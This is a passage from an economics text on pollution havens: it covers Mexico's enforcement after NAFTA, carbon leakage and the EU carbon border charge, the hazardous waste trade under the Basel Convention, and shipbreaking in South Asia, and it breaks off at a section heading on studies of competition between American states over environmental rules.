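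Richer countries became cleaner partly because their governments made polluters clean up, but Mexico's government did less of this after NAFTA than before. It had increased environmental spending and inspections while the agreement was being debated. After 1994, spending fell by 45 percent in real terms and inspections fell by more than 40 percent. Even at the peak, inspectors visited only about 6 percent of firms a year. The economic crisis of 1995 forced cuts across the government, but environmental spending did not recover, unlike spending on many other programs.

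The three governments had also signed an environmental side agreement to NAFTA, which created a joint commission. The commission helped Mexico set up a public register of factory pollution and let citizens' groups file complaints against governments. But its budget was $9 million a year, while environmental damage in Mexico came to more than $36 billion.

Enforcement is still a problem. Zinc Nacional's plant near Monterrey recovers zinc from hundreds of thousands of tons of hazardous dust from American steelworks. EHN's *US hazardous waste sent to Mexico raises concerns about toxic exposure* reports that journalists from The Guardian and Quinto Elemento Lab, a Mexican investigative group, found lead, arsenic and cadmium in nearby homes and schools. The highest indoor lead reading was 1,760 times the level at which American authorities call for action. In December 2025, after the journalists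 published their findings, the Mexican government fined the company about $4.8 million and ordered a cleanup, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico fines Zinc Nacional for contaminating homes and schools in Monterrey*. The findings are good evidence of harm near the plant, but they do not establish that weaker rules brought the waste to Mexico.

The critics were mostly wrong about why Mexico would become more polluted. If most factories had come to avoid environmental rules, enforcing those rules would have driven many of them away. But Gallagher argues that Mexico could raise its standards at least to American levels without losing investment, because pollution control costs so little compared with labor and other expenses. That is probably true of electronics and car-parts plants. Battery recyclers might well leave or shrink, but if Litzow and colleagues are right about the damage to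 children's schooling, Mexico could still be better off.

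## Carbon leakage from Europe and the charge on imports

When old car batteries went to Mexico, the lead pollution went with them and Americans got cleaner air. A country gets no such benefit from driving away carbon dioxide emissions, because the gas warms the climate equally wherever it is released. The European Union (EU) began charging its factories for carbon dioxide in 2005, when most of the world charged nothing, so Europe is the best place to measure how much of a local cut in emissions is offset by increases abroad.

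### How the carbon market works

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) limits the total amount of carbon dioxide that more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries may release. The limit falls over time. Governments issue one permit for each tonne under the limit, and every year each plant must hand in a permit for each tonne it emitted. Plants can trade permits, so those that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell permits to those that cannot.

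After companies warned that they would otherwise have to leave, governments for years gave manufacturers most of their permits free, a practice called free allocation. Since 2013 the number of free permits has depended on a plant's output and on a benchmark based on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of European plants making the same product.

Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, free permits cover the benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, and a permit costs €50. The steelworks pays for only 0.6 tonnes, or €30 per tonne of steel, instead of €100. It still gains €50 for each tonne of emissions it cuts, because it can buy one fewer permit or sell a spare one. Free permits therefore remove most of the incentive to move production out of Europe without weakening the incentive to cut emissions.

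Free permits also have drawbacks. Governments give up the money they would have raised by selling them. And since most of the carbon cost isn't passed on in the price of steel, builders have little reason to use less steel or switch to timber.

### How carbon leaks

Carbon leaks fastest through production. When a European steelworks' costs rise, it runs fewer shifts, and a Turkish or Indian competitor fills the orders. Leakage through investment is slower because the owner keeps the European plant running until it wears out, then builds the next one elsewhere.

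Carbon can also leak through fuel prices, even if European factories lose no business to foreign competitors. If Europe stops burning coal that would have released 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the world price of coal falls. Buyers elsewhere may then burn enough extra coal to release, say, 15 million tonnes, which is a leakage rate of 15 percent.

Leakage can also be negative, meaning that a carbon price in one place reduces emissions elsewhere. A company that develops a more efficient furnace for its European plants may install it in its Brazilian ones too.

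### What the models predicted

Economists first estimated leakage by simulating the world economy. Simulations of the Kyoto Protocol's targets produced leakage rates from below zero to 100 percent, according to *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021). The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how readily buyers switch from European to foreign steel.

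Dechezleprêtre and colleagues built a smaller model of a single multinational. In it, a European carbon price shifts work from the company's European plants to its foreign ones, but it also raises the company's costs and prices, so the company sells less everywhere. If the foreign plants gain 10 units of work from the shift and lose 4 to lower sales, their emissions rise and carbon leaks. If they lose 12, their emissions fall and leakage is negative. Carbon leaks only if the company can switch between its plants more easily than its customers can do without its product.

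In the model, the effect can also change direction as the carbon price rises. At a low price, new technology may not be worth buying, so the company only shifts a little work abroad. A higher price makes the technology worthwhile, and it may spread to the foreign plants. At a very high price, too little production remains in Europe to justify investing in cleaner methods there, and carbon leaks again. A finding of no leakage at one price may therefore not hold at a much higher one.

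### French factories under the carbon price

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares French manufacturers inside and outside the ETS from 1996 to 2012. The comparison is possible because the rules apply to individual plants above a certain size. A company with one 25-megawatt boiler plant and one 5-megawatt plant falls under the ETS because the larger plant exceeds the 20-megawatt threshold. A company with two 15-megawatt plants has the same total capacity but is exempt.

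They matched each regulated company with an unregulated one in the same industry that had been similar in 2000, before firms knew what the system would look like. Emissions in the two groups followed similar paths until trading began in 2005, when the regulated companies' emissions dropped sharply. The system cut their emissions by 14 percent in its first phase (2005 to 2007) and by 16 percent in its second (2008 to 2012).

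Colmer and colleagues found no detectable fall in output or employment, both of which should have fallen if regulated companies had lost business to foreign rivals. They also found no sign that companies were buying the dirtiest parts of their products instead of making them. The companies did not import more materials and parts, or ones whose production emitted more carbon, and they did not replace their own boilers with purchased electricity. They invested in cleaner equipment.

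A company can cut emissions without producing less if new equipment also saves fuel. Suppose a new kiln would cost a glassmaker €1 million a year, save €900,000 in fuel and cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes. Without a carbon price, the glassmaker would lose €100,000 a year on it. At a carbon price of €15 a tonne, the lower emissions are worth another €150,000, so the kiln becomes worth buying. Once the kiln is running, each extra bottle takes less fuel to make, and the glassmaker has no reason to make fewer.

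The comparison is weakest for the biggest polluters. The typical regulated company emitted about 40 times as much as the typical unregulated one before matching, and about 2.6 times as much afterwards. Only 149 of the 252 regulated companies remained in the matched sample. Those that dropped out probably include many of the largest emitters, such as steelworks, because there are hardly any large steelworks outside the system to match them with. These are also the companies most likely to suffer from a carbon price.

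Colmer and colleagues report that, in studies of other countries, the system did not consistently harm companies' performance, but estimates of its effect on emissions vary. Researchers found cuts in Norway, none in Germany, and in Lithuania only a fall in emissions per unit of output. Where a carbon price did not reduce emissions, the absence of leakage does not show that emissions can be cut without it.

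### Multinationals and trade

Multinationals should be especially likely to shift production, since they already have plants abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used emissions data that 1,122 multinationals reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that collects such data for investors. The ETS covered 261 of these companies. If it had pushed their emissions abroad, Europe's share of their worldwide emissions should have fallen relative to its share at the other companies.

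They found no such shift between 2007 and 2014, even among companies that the European Commission considered most at risk. Their estimates rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe, which is consistent with cleaner technology spreading within a company.

Like the earlier comparison of multinationals from strict and lax countries, this test leaves out any rise in emissions at foreign competitors. Trade data can capture such a rise. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Naegele and Zaklan that found no increase in Europe's net imports caused by the carbon price, measured in either money or embodied emissions. Earlier studies of cement, steel and aluminum reached similar conclusions.

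Other evidence does point to some leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries that took on targets under the Kyoto Protocol exported 14 percent less, and that the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets rose by 8 percent. China's exports were booming in the same years, which makes the protocol's effect hard to isolate.

Research on foreign investment is also less reassuring. Borghesi and colleagues found that the ETS led Italian companies to open slightly more subsidiaries abroad and had a larger effect on production at the subsidiaries they owned. Koch and Basse Mama found that the system encouraged some German companies to invest abroad, mainly those with less capital tied up in plants. This fits the American evidence that industries with light equipment move most easily. Investment is also the slowest route for leakage, so its effects might take longer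 to appear in emissions than the eight years Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied.

None of these comparisons would show leakage through fuel prices. If lower European demand makes coal cheaper, it gets cheaper for every plant abroad, including those of companies outside the ETS, so the comparison between companies does not change.

### Permits were cheap and mostly free

The most serious objection to the reassuring results is that the carbon price barely tested whether companies would leave. Permits rose above €30 in the first phase, then lost half their value in April 2006, when figures showed that the limit on emissions was too loose to force cuts. By the end of 2007 they were almost worthless. They returned to €30 in 2008, but for most of the next four years they cost between €8 and €15, and manufacturers still got most of theirs free.

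A steelworks that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and has free permits for 1.4 of them, paid €9 per tonne of steel when the permit price was €15. At the latest price of about €82, and without free permits, it would pay about €165. If steel sells for €650 a tonne, the cost rises from about 1 percent of the price to 25 percent. By comparison, the American industries with the highest pollution control costs spent about 3 percent of sales on them.

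The low price does not fully explain why there was so little leakage. French companies cut emissions without sending the work abroad, so the system was strict enough to change what they did. Colmer and colleagues also point out that free permits should not weaken the incentive to cut, since a company can sell any it doesn't use. But their study could not test whether the free permits kept companies in France. The evidence shows that a modest carbon price with generous free permits caused little leakage, though it is a much weaker guide to what would happen at €82 without free permits.

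### The charge on imports

In response, the EU is phasing out the free permits and charging importers for carbon instead. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has applied to imports since January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizer, electricity and hydrogen.

An importer must hand in one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide that it owes for. The certificates cost the same as ETS permits, on average. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the price in 2026 is the average at the ETS auctions in each quarter, and that it will change weekly from 2027. The number of certificates owed per tonne of goods is

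certificates = E − (B × f) − (A / p)

where E is the emissions from making the goods, B is the benchmark, f is the share of free permits that European producers still get, A is any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad, and p is the price of a certificate. Subtracting free permits is necessary because otherwise the importer would pay for emissions that a European rival could release free.

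The certificate price was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 in the second, according to SteelOrbis. Crane (2026) reported in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* that it rose to €82.32 in the third. Under a 2023 law, f is 97.5 percent in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034. The table shows the bill for a tonne of imported steel whose production released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, the third-quarter price throughout and no carbon price abroad.

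| Year | Share of free permits left | Emissions to pay for (tonnes) | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 0.635 | €52 |
| 2028 | 90% | 0.74 | €61 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1.279 | €105 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2 | €165 |

Almost all of the 2026 bill is for the 0.6 tonnes by which this steel's emissions exceed the benchmark. The loss of free permits adds only about €3 so far. A European steelworks with the same emissions would pay the same for its permits, so the charge removes the advantage of making steel for Europe in a country without a carbon price.

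*CBAM certificates and price*, on Luxembourg's environment portal, explains that an importer without verified emissions must use a default figure for the product and country, with a mark-up to encourage companies to measure. If that figure were 2.5 tonnes and the benchmark stayed the same, the 2026 bill would be €93 instead of €52.

No importer has paid the charge yet. Importers will start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026), and the first declarations are due by the end of September 2027.

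### Who pays, and where the steel goes

Pass-through is the share of a cost that ends up in prices. If European steel prices rise by the full amount of the charge, European buyers pay it, and foreign producers lose only the sales that the higher prices discourage. If prices rise by less, foreign producers or importers absorb the rest. If pass-through were 36 percent, for example, a charge of €52 would add about €19 to the price and leave sellers to absorb about €33.

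Gianfranco Imperato, who runs the steel trading company Trasteel, expects steel buyers to pay the full cost of the charge. He put the total for steel at up to €5 billion a year in an interview reported by the Russian trade journal Металлургический бюллетень (*Trasteel*, 2026). A trader has an interest in saying that customers will bear the cost, but Imperato may be right in the short run if European buyers have few other suppliers.

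Low pass-through would hurt European steelmakers, who need higher prices to cover their own carbon costs as their free permits disappear. They will not get those prices if foreign sellers absorb most of the charge. Some have a surplus of free permits to fall back on, which they must decide whether to sell, keep or use (Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher, 2026, *EU ETS free allowances*).

Early trade figures are hard to interpret because the EU has tightened its quotas on steel imports at the same time. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* lists the new charge, the quotas and a shortage of people to verify emissions as pressures on Asian exporters of stainless steel. If their sales to Europe fall, it will take careful work to separate the effect of the carbon charge from the others.

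Exporters could also pay less without cutting any emissions, by sending Europe their cleanest goods. Suppose a foreign company has a clean steelworks that emits 0.5 tonnes per tonne of steel and a dirty one that emits 2, each making a million tonnes of steel a year. It used to send Europe half a million tonnes from each. Now it sends Europe all the clean steel and sells the dirty steel elsewhere. The emissions embodied in European imports fall from 1.25 million tonnes to 0.5 million, but the company still emits 2.5 million tonnes in total.

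This rerouting gets harder as more markets charge for carbon. Britain plans to start its own border charge in 2027, but the illustrative rates it published in October imply a much lower cost than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026). An exporter that can sell to either market would then do better to send its dirtier steel to Britain.

The charge also fails to prevent two kinds of leakage. It does not help a European steelmaker selling in Egypt or Brazil, which will have to pay for all its emissions while its rivals there may pay for none, and it cannot stop other countries from burning more coal when coal becomes cheaper.

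### A reason for other countries to price carbon

The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives foreign governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves. If a steelmaker had already paid €20 in carbon costs at home on the tonne in the example, the 2026 bill would drop from €52 to €32. The company would pay the same total, but its own government would get €20 of it. For steel sold to Europe, a country therefore no longer attracts industry by charging nothing for carbon, and the EU collects money that the country could have collected itself.

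Turkey is the clearest case. It is the second-largest supplier, by weight, of the goods the charge covers (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*), and it has been building its own carbon market. In November 2026 the Commission set out how importers can deduct foreign carbon prices and explicitly recognized the Turkish market (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

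The incentive is weaker for a country that sells little to Europe. If only 5 percent of its steel goes there, its government would have to charge all its steelworks for carbon, or design a charge for exports alone, to keep the money Europe would otherwise collect on that 5 percent.

### What developing countries object to

India, China and other developing countries have called the charge unfair and protectionist. They point to the 1992 UN climate convention, which gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities" and expects rich ones to lead. Europe industrialized on coal without paying for the damage, but under the charge an Indian steelworks pays the same price per tonne of emissions as a German one. Since Indian production emits more, as the accounts of embodied emissions showed, the Indian steelworks would also pay for more tonnes. Russia filed its own complaint with the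 World Trade Organization in 2025.

The EU defends the charge by saying that foreign and European producers pay the same. That answers the accusation of protectionism fairly well, provided that free permits disappear as the charge rises. It does not answer the objection about who should pay for climate change, because charging all factories the same does not account for the large differences between countries in income and past emissions.

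The objection would be stronger if the pollutant were sulfur dioxide. An Indian town that accepts more of it in return for jobs bears most of the harm itself, so Europeans would have little justification for charging for it. Carbon dioxide harms people everywhere, including Europe, so the usual argument for letting each country choose its own standard does not apply.

The EU could return the revenue from the import charge to the countries whose exporters pay it, which would keep the incentive to cut emissions while removing most of the transfer from poor countries to rich ones. In June 2026, the EU's member governments supported continued help for the least developed countries through the EU budget and international climate funds, according to SteelRadar. That help is general aid rather than a return of the revenue, and it may not go to the countries whose exporters lose sales.

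### Products made from steel

Charging for imported steel but not for imported goods made of steel creates a new route for carbon leakage. A European maker of machine parts buys steel whose price includes a carbon cost, while a foreign competitor can use steel without that cost and ship the finished part to Europe without paying the charge. The charge might therefore protect European steelworks but not the manufacturers that buy their steel. These manufacturers may also find it easier to move, because they usually have less money tied up in one site than a steelworks does.

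On December 1, 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to close part of this gap, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). From January 2028, the charge would also cover 417 products, mostly industrial goods, that contain a lot of steel or aluminum. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists three tests for choosing them. Carbon must account for at least 5 percent of the product's cost, imports must make up at least 10 percent of the EU market, and making the product must release at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

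The value of imports under the charge would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The first two tests resemble what the American research found about who leaves, since they select goods that are expensive to produce under the rule and already easy to trade. A product that just misses a threshold stays exposed, though, and the new limit creates the same problem at the next stage of production. If the charge applies to a machine part but not to the finished machine, the manufacturer has a reason to assemble the machine abroad.

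The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Companies deciding where to build a plant that will run for 30 years have to guess how often governments will use these exemptions and whether the free permits will end in 2034. In September 2026, Euronews' *Five EU states push Brussels to ease carbon costs for industry* (2026) reported new pressure from inside the EU to make the system cheaper for manufacturers. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, must still formally adopt the December deal.

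## Trade in hazardous waste and old ships

Pollution control is a small part of the cost of making paper or steel, but safe disposal is nearly the whole cost of getting rid of toxic sludge, and a place with weak rules can remove most of that cost. Waste is also easy to move, since its owner needs only a ship, not a new factory. Weak rules should therefore attract waste more readily than factories, as they attracted old car batteries to Mexico.

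### Two prices for the same sludge

In 2006 the tanker *Probo Koala* reached Amsterdam carrying about 500 cubic meters of foul-smelling waste. The trading company Trafigura had used the ship to wash a dirty petroleum product with caustic soda. When the port's waste company realized what the tanks held, it raised its price to roughly €1,000 per cubic meter. Trafigura had the waste pumped back on board, and the ship later unloaded it in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, where a local contractor charged about $35 per cubic meter and dumped it around the city. Ivorian authorities blamed the waste for at least 15 deaths, and more than 100,000 people sought medical help. Trafigura denied that the waste could have killed anyone, but paid about $200 million to settle with the Ivorian government. The contractor charged so much less mainly because it did not treat the waste; lower wages explain little of the difference.

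Similar cases had caused a scandal in the 1980s. The *Khian Sea* left Philadelphia in 1986 with about 14,000 tons of incinerator ash. After several countries turned the ship away, the crew unloaded part of the ash on a beach in Haiti, calling it fertilizer, and dumped the rest at sea. In 1988 Nigerians discovered that Italian traders had stored thousands of drums of toxic waste in the village of Koko, in a yard they rented for about $100 a month.

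### The Summers memo

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo asking whether the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. It called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the country with the lowest wages "impeccable". After the memo leaked, Summers said the passage was meant to be sardonic, but its three arguments are ones an economist could make seriously:

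- Illness costs less in lost earnings where wages are low.
- The first units of pollution probably do less harm than later ones, so countries with clean air, including many in Africa, were "UNDER-polluted".
- People value a clean environment more as they get richer. A slightly higher risk of prostate cancer matters more in a country where most people live long enough to get it.

Suppose people in a rich town would pay $1,000 to avoid living near a load of waste, and people in a poor town would pay $100. If the rich town pays the poor one $300 to take it, both are better off.

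That conclusion depends on who gets the $300. In Koko the landowner received the rent, although the neighbors were exposed to the fumes. It also depends on the neighbors knowing what is in the drums, because otherwise the $100 is only a guess. The deeper objection is that even an accurate $100 may measure only how little money people have. The same waste would make people in both towns equally ill, and counting the illness as a tenth as bad because its victims are poor is a moral choice hidden in the arithmetic. José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, told Summers that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane".

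The memo noted that objections based on rights, morality or missing markets could be used against almost any proposal for freer trade. That is true of the moral objections, but the practical ones are much stronger for waste than for most goods. People living near a dump may never learn why they are ill, whereas someone who buys bad shoes finds out quickly and stops buying them.

Economists often accept a limited version of this objection. In *Waste of Effort?*, Kellenberg and Levinson (2013) note that trade in waste benefits both sides if every country regulates disposal properly. Where a government cannot do so, restricting imports may be the next best policy.

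### What the Basel Convention requires

Governments adopted the Basel Convention in 1989, after scandals over hazardous waste dumping, and it took effect in 1992. Its main rule, prior informed consent, requires an exporter to tell the importing country what is coming and wait for written approval. Countries may ban imports of hazardous waste, and exporting countries must respect those bans. Members may not trade such waste with countries outside the treaty unless they have a separate agreement that protects the environment as well as the convention does.

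Critics thought the Basel Convention's consent requirement made the trade respectable without reducing it, because a poor government could just sign the forms. In 1995 members therefore adopted the Ban Amendment, which prohibits exports of hazardous waste from the OECD, the EU and Liechtenstein to all other countries, even if the importer agrees. A dispute over how many countries had to ratify the amendment kept it from taking effect until December 2019, although many that ratified it had already put the ban into their own laws.

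Later amendments extended the consent rule to waste that may not be hazardous. Since 2021 exporters have needed consent for dirty or mixed plastic, but not for clean, sorted plastic meant for recycling. Since 2025 they have also needed it for all electronic waste.

### Ways around the treaty

The United States is not a party to the Basel Convention, and its own law treats few used electronics as hazardous waste. An American exporter can therefore often legally ship old computers to a country that breaks the treaty by letting them in. The importing country has to catch them at the port.

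Exporters can also get around waste rules by mislabeling their cargo. The *Khian Sea*'s ash was labeled "fertilizer", and Trafigura described the *Probo Koala*'s sludge as ordinary tank washings, which come under different rules. A Dutch court later fined Trafigura for exporting the waste illegally and concealing how dangerous it was.

Second-hand goods are the hardest cases, because a used television counts as waste only if it does not work. A study for the Basel Convention's secretariat estimated that about 30 percent of the used electronics that Ghana imported in 2009 did not work. Local repairers could fix about half of those, so a ban on broken electronics would have kept out useful goods too. Testing every item before export would separate working goods from broken ones, but exporters save money by not testing.

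### Did the treaty reduce the trade?

Kellenberg's *Trading wastes* (2012) compared trade in waste among 92 countries with an index of how strict their environmental rules were. When a country's rules became weaker relative to a trading partner's, it imported more waste. This is good evidence of a pollution haven effect in waste itself, rather than in the factories that produce it.

The waste trade grew nearly fivefold between 1992 and 2008, from 45 to 221 million tons, although a treaty that blocked such shipments should have reduced them. In 2008, the traded waste weighed more than four times as much as all the passenger cars shipped between countries.

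Growth alone does not prove that the treaty failed, since the trade might have grown even faster without it. Kellenberg and Levinson therefore compared shipments among 124 countries before and after each one joined. When they followed the same pairs of countries over time, they found no sign that joining reduced waste exports. Countries that had joined did export about a third less waste than similar countries that had not, but probably because countries whose waste exports were already low or falling were readier to join.

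The Ban Amendment allows a more precise test because it prohibits rich countries from exporting hazardous waste to poorer countries but not to each other. The table shows average yearly shipments from a rich country to one trading partner, in thousands of tons.

| Destination | Before the exporter ratified the ban | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 88 | 105 |
| Other countries | 17 | 34 |

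If the ban had worked, exports to poorer countries should have fallen relative to exports to rich ones. Both rose by about 17,000 tons, which doubled exports to poorer countries. Kellenberg and Levinson also checked whether exporters were getting around the ban by sending waste through rich countries that had not ratified it, and found no sign of this.

The one apparent success was in a narrower group of 20 especially hazardous kinds of waste. Poorer countries' imports of these from rich countries were 44 percent lower after they had ratified the ban. But a poorer country could refuse such waste without a treaty, so ratification may only have formalized a decision its government had already made.

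Customs records only roughly match what the treaty covers. They list a crushed car as scrap metal whether or not its oil was drained, but the Basel rules may treat only the undrained car as hazardous. If most of the scrap was harmless, an effect on the hazardous part could be hard to see. Smuggled waste would not appear as waste at all. The data also end in 2008, long before the newer rules on plastic and electronics.

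### Importers who want the material

Much traded waste is valuable. A scrap dealer who buys old copper wire wants the copper, and would buy it even from a country with weaker environmental rules than the dealer's own. In *What Drives the Global Waste Trade?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether demand for materials or the pollution haven effect better explains trade in 34 kinds of waste among 117 countries from 1996 to 2020. About half of the trade by value was between rich countries, and only 28 percent went from rich countries to poorer ones.

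Countries that bought more raw materials and parts for their factories also imported more waste, whether they were rich or poor. Differences in environmental strictness mattered mainly for waste exports from rich countries to poorer ones, and more for paper and metal than for plastic. These differences mattered less when poorer countries adopted recycling policies, which suggests that poorer countries can make themselves less attractive as dumping grounds.

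The measure of strictness is weak because it relies on carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of national income, which have little to do with landfills. An index of environmental performance gave a similar overall result but covered less than a quarter of the data.

A single shipment can involve both motives, recovering materials and avoiding disposal costs. Wellhausen (2023) points out in *Waste Not, Want Not* that importers buy waste to recover raw materials, and that whatever is left over is trash in the importing country. Suppose a ton of mixed plastic yields $200 of recycled pellets and costs $140 to buy, sort and wash. Disposing of the unusable part costs $100 at a proper landfill or $5 in a ditch. The importer loses $40 by obeying the rules and makes $55 by ignoring them. The importer wants the plastic, but the trade is profitable only if the unusable part is dumped.

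### After China stopped buying

China was the largest buyer of plastic waste, with about 45 percent of the world's imports since 1992, or around 70 percent including Hong Kong. Its factories needed cheap material, and ships that had carried Chinese goods abroad had empty containers to fill on the way back. The waste also polluted the country's land, water and air. At the start of 2018 China banned most plastic waste imports.

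Some of the plastic then went to landfills in the countries that had produced it, and much of the rest went to Southeast Asia, where recyclers could not process it all. In response, Indonesia began inspecting every load of scrap paper and plastic in 2018, and Thailand and Vietnam also cracked down, as World Politics Review's *Cuts to Waste Imports in East Asia Put Pressure on World’s Producers* describes. India announced a ban on scrap plastic in 2019.

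The shift shows that exporters can find new destinations for waste within months, but not that they choose the countries with the weakest rules. *Fending off waste from the west* (Balkevicius et al.) studied an earlier Chinese crackdown and found no significant rise in waste going to the developing countries with the weakest rules. The places that took the plastic China turned away had ports, factories and buyers for pellets, which the most loosely regulated countries often lack.

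Since November 21, 2026, the EU has banned exports of plastic waste to countries outside the OECD. After two and a half years, those countries can apply to receive it if they show that they can handle it properly. Turkey, an OECD member, can still import it with consent, so some of the plastic may go there instead.

### How old ships reach the beach

A ship at the end of its life contains thousands of tons of steel, along with asbestos, heavy metals and leftover oil. In South Asia, crews drive ships onto tidal mudflats at high tide, a practice called beaching, and workers cut them up there. Spilled oil washes out with the tide, and workers die from explosions, gas, falls and falling steel.

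Yards worldwide dismantled 321 ships in 2025, 214 of them in South Asia, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026). Three beaches, in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, handled 85 percent of the tonnage. At least 11 workers died there that year and 62 were injured. The group campaigns against dismantling ships on beaches, but United Nations figures cited in Ahmed's *HKC and Basel* give the three countries a similar share, 84 percent, in 2024. The group has counted at least 470 deaths in South Asian yards since 2009, Argus Media reports.

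Shipowners sell to yards in Bangladesh because those yards pay more. Suppose a ship contains 10,000 tons of steel, and a Bangladeshi yard pays $400 a ton while one that meets European standards pays $250. Choosing the safer yard would cost the owner $1.5 million. Weak rules explain only part of such a gap, because wages are also lower in Bangladesh and its mills need steel. Shipbreaking is another trade in which the buyer wants the material and also saves money by handling the rest badly.

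Owners seldom sell old ships directly to a shipbreaking yard. They usually sell to a company called a cash buyer, which often changes the ship's flag before selling it on. The flag largely determines which law applies. Under EU rules, ships flying an EU country's flag may go only to yards on an approved list, which includes none in South Asia. Many countries offer flags of convenience, registering foreign-owned ships for a fee and supervising them lightly. The gas carrier *Seapeak Asia* flew the Spanish flag until September 2025, then that of the Bahamas, and from December that of St. Kitts and Nevis. It was beached in Bangladesh, where, according to local sources, it struck and killed two workers as it came ashore at night.

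Flags of convenience are an extreme case of the spillover problem. St. Kitts and Nevis collects the fee for registering an old ship, but the harm from scrapping it falls on people in Bangladesh, so the St. Kitts and Nevis government has almost no reason of its own to be strict.

Under the Basel Convention, an old ship on its way to a scrapyard can count as hazardous waste, so its Ban Amendment should stop rich countries from sending the ship to South Asia. But a ship can be waste and a working vessel at the same time. An owner can wait until the ship is on the high seas to announce that it will be scrapped, and then it is unclear which country exported it. Human Rights Watch traced a ship that exploded in a Bangladeshi yard in 2021, injuring a worker. The company behind the ship, the port it left and the dealers who sold it could all escape liability.

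### The Hong Kong Convention

Governments adopted a separate treaty for ships, the Hong Kong Convention, in 2009, but it took effect only on June 26, 2025. Ships must carry a list of their hazardous materials, yards must write a recycling plan for each ship, and governments must make sure yards comply. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan have all joined. The treaty does not ban beaching, which probably made it easier for these countries to accept, because a ban would have shut down most of their yards or forced the yards to rebuild.

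Bangladesh has declared 23 of its 31 yards "green", according to IANS's *Rising accident rate exposes Bangladesh claim of 'green' shipbreaking yards* (2026). On August 14, 2026, toxic gas killed workers dismantling the gas carrier *Rasi* at one of the certified yards. Inspectors had taken legal action against the yard a month earlier for repeated safety failures, according to Schuler's *Nine Workers Killed at Hong Kong Convention-Certified Shipbreaking Yard in Bangladesh* (2026). The death toll later rose to ten, including a 17-year-old. A Bangladeshi newspaper counted 84 accidents, 15 deaths and 81 injuries at the country's yards since the Hong Kong Convention took effect.

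These figures show that a certificate does not make a yard safe. Earlier accidents often went unreported, so the figures do not show whether the treaty has made the yards safer. The shipping association BIMCO argues in *What's happening in ship recycling?* (2026) that India has been improving its yards since 2012 and that the rest of the region is following.

Shipowners could demand higher standards from the yards that scrap their ships. According to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *European Parliament says NO to beaching on the European List*, yards in the EU dismantled only 5 percent of the tonnage of EU ships scrapped between 2019 and 2025, although they had room for far more. In 2026 the European Commission proposed adding two Indian beaching yards to the approved list after finding that they met EU requirements. The European Parliament objected on November 25, partly because European yards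 that had paid for higher standards would face cheaper competitors with the same approval. The vote does not bind the Commission, and the EU's member governments will decide on the proposal.

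## How governments respond to their rivals' rules

Most factories stay where they are when environmental rules differ, but a government that fears losing them may weaken its rules anyway. To find out how often this happens, economists and political scientists have compared governments' actions with those of their rivals. Nearly all of these studies find that governments respond to one another, but their findings differ on whether the response amounts to a race to the bottom.

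### How the test works

American states are convenient to study because they do most of the enforcement of federal pollution law. The EPA sets national standards, and a state can run the program if its rules are at least as strict. In 2003, state agencies carried out 96 percent of Clean Water Act inspections and took 88 percent of the actions against violators (Konisky 2007, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*). A state that wants to please a company can't relax the federal standard, but it can send fewer inspectors.

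The basic test estimates

E = δ × R + other influences

where E is a state's enforcement, such as inspections per 100 plants, R is the average among its rivals, and δ measures how closely the state follows them. If δ is 0.5 and the rivals cut their inspections from 40 to 30, the state cuts its own by 5. The researcher has to decide who the rivals are. Konisky used eight economic regions and gave populous states more weight, so Ohio's rivals are Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin.

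Ohio also influences Indiana, and a slump in the steel industry might shrink both states' budgets. To isolate Indiana's effect on Ohio, researchers use the rivals' incomes, populations and similar traits as instruments, much as Levinson and Taylor used other industries' pollution. This works if Indiana's income affects Ohio's inspections only by changing Indiana's inspections, which is a strong assumption for neighbors whose economies are linked.

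Even a reliable positive δ shows only that states' rules move together, which would also happen if all the states were tightening them. Researchers therefore check whether a state responds differently to laxer rivals than to stricter ones.

| Pattern | When rivals are laxer | When rivals are stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | State loosens | State does not respond |
| Race to the top | State does not respond | State tightens |
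| Imitation in both directions | State loosens | State tightens |

In a race to the bottom, a state with laxer rules than its rivals has an advantage and no reason to give it up.

### Four American studies

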